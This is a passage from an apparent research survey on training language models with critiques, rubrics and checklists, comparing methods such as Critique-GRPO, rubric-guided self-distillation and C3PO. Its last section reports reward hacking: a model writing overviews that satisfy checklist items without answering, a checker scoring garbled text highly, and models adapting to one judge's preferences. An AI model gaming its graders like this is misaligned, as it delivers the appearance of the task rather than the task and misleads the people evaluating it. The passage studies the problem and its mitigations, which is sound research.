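Song and colleagues report that, on the logic puzzles, practice in revising after critiques generally did not improve first drafts until the training explicitly linked the revisions to the first drafts. Binary Matrix is a large exception, since ordinary training with critiques already raised its score to 95.0%. The gains on mathematics and general writing are modest, and none of the tests uses instructions with a checklist.

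*Critique-GRPO* (2025) also learns from first responses and critique-guided revisions together, and did better than training on numerical feedback alone across eight reasoning tasks.

A related approach needs no draft-specific critique. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one model. One copy, the student, sees only the question and writes a response. The other, the teacher, has fixed weights and also sees the grading criteria. At every token of the response, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student gets guidance on each token instead of one score at the end. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses the same design but adds an earlier stage in which the system learns to produce the criteria for each question.

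Seeing the criteria raised the teacher's scores by 31 to 46 points on medical and science questions, depending on the model. The student gained only part of this. For Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, including the criteria in the prompt added 45 points, while training on them added 11.9 points when the prompt left them out. That isn't surprising, because the criteria differ from question to question and the student has to guess them.

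The same fact limits how much the method can help with instruction-following. If a user states every requirement, the student already has the criteria, and the teacher has little additional information. Feedback on the errors in a particular draft would still add information, so the approach of Song and colleagues is a better fit for violations of stated requirements.

### Words compared with verdicts

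Several experiments tested whether detailed feedback helps more than a bare verdict. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, learning from revisions worked less well on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. Bezalel and colleagues replaced CORGI's reports with "Your output is incorrect. Please try again." in both training and testing. On the task with a word limit and a required last word, Llama 2 trained this way did considerably worse than with full reports, but still better than the untrained model given the same message.

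So detailed text can help a model learn, at least compared with a single verdict on the whole answer. But we can't tell from either experiment whether explanations add anything to a list of verdicts on separate requirements. A CORGI report includes both the violated requirement and the measured value, and the bare notice omits both, so comparing the two doesn't separate their effects. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the critiques came from a model nearly 30 times the size of the learner. They may have included how to solve the problem as well as what was wrong, so part of the gain could have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

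Rezaei and colleagues' main comparison comes from the other side. Their method uses the text of the criteria and no verdicts, while their GRPO baseline uses verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and never shows the model the text. Averaged over four models, the two were practically level:

| Questions | Gain from the text of the criteria | Gain from verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
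| Science | 4.9 points | 4.5 points |

With a stronger judge, GRPO did better in some settings. The main advantage of using text here was that it required no calls to the judge, while GRPO required about a million for the medical questions alone.

IF-CRITIC would suit a direct test of whether explanations help, because it already writes one for every verdict. With the same instructions and drafts, one model could train on revisions written from the verdicts alone, and another on revisions written from the verdicts and explanations. If the two models performed equally well, Wen and colleagues would lose nothing by discarding the explanations.

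### Lessons applied too widely

Feedback on one draft usually has a limited scope. If the shop says that a reply to a customer should be under 100 words, it doesn't want the same limit on an instruction manual. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem of scope with 100 pieces of feedback, such as a request to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation.

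Their method, C3PO, has GPT-4 invent prompts to which the feedback applies and *near-scope* prompts that look similar but to which it doesn't, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A third set contains unrelated prompts. The model answers the relevant prompts, then revises those answers according to the feedback. The training loss has three parts:

loss = DPO loss on relevant prompts + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated prompts + λ₂ × imitation loss on near-scope prompts

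The first part teaches the model to prefer its revised answers. The other two teach it to keep answering as it did before, and λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of these two parts.

Stephan and colleagues scored Mistral 7B on two measures. The first was how much better its answers followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the maximum. The second was how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same, with 0 as the ideal.

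| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitating revised answers, with examples of when not to change | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on relevant prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but the model also followed it in many cases where it didn't apply, despite instructions to be selective. C3PO was somewhat less effective where the feedback applied, but it avoided most of this overapplication. The model is old, and newer ones may be better at judging from the prompt alone when feedback applies. Overapplication is still worth testing for, because scores on the relevant prompts alone wouldn't have revealed it.

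An alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged. NLPG, a system from Liu and colleagues, stores lessons from past failures as text, each attached to a type of task or a step in the program. It adopts a new set of lessons only if tests on held-out examples show a gain without too many regressions. A bad lesson is also easier to find and delete in text than in the model's weights.

### Training that exploits the checklist

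Reward hacking is a risk in training as well as in revision. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote a high-level overview instead of the response itself. Such an overview can touch on every checklist item. So they added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

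A code checker can also miss errors. One example instruction asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The program gave a score of 100 to a response that mixed Spanish words with fragments of other languages, while the model judge gave it 0. Averaging the two scores limits the effect of the program's error, but training on the program's score alone would not have discouraged such text.

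Evidence from 2026 suggests the problem persists with newer judges. Rezaei and colleagues found that GRPO made the Qwen2.5 models' answers much longer but didn't consistently score higher than their own method. Their method reached its best medical score with the 7B model, with answers roughly half as long as GRPO's. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy some item on a list. Rezaei and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mahmoud and others in which models trained against one judge increasingly adapted to its particular preferences. Their responses scored highly with that judge, but a panel of stronger judges from other model families didn't prefer them.

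Rezaei and colleagues remove the judge from training, which prevents a model from exploiting that judge's errors. This doesn't fill gaps in the criteria, so a teacher that reads an incomplete list can still produce a text that satisfies the list and little else.

As in tests of revision, an independent judge should therefore do the final grading. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade responses on CFBench and SysBench, so the measured gains from training with IF-CRITIC don't depend on IF-CRITIC's own judgments. Two model judges can still share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers. The Multi-IF results are less exposed to this problem because programs check the requirements. On that benchmark, the GRPO-trained Qwen model's score rose from 76.1% to 81.9% on the first turn of a conversation and from 51.4% to 58.8% on the third.
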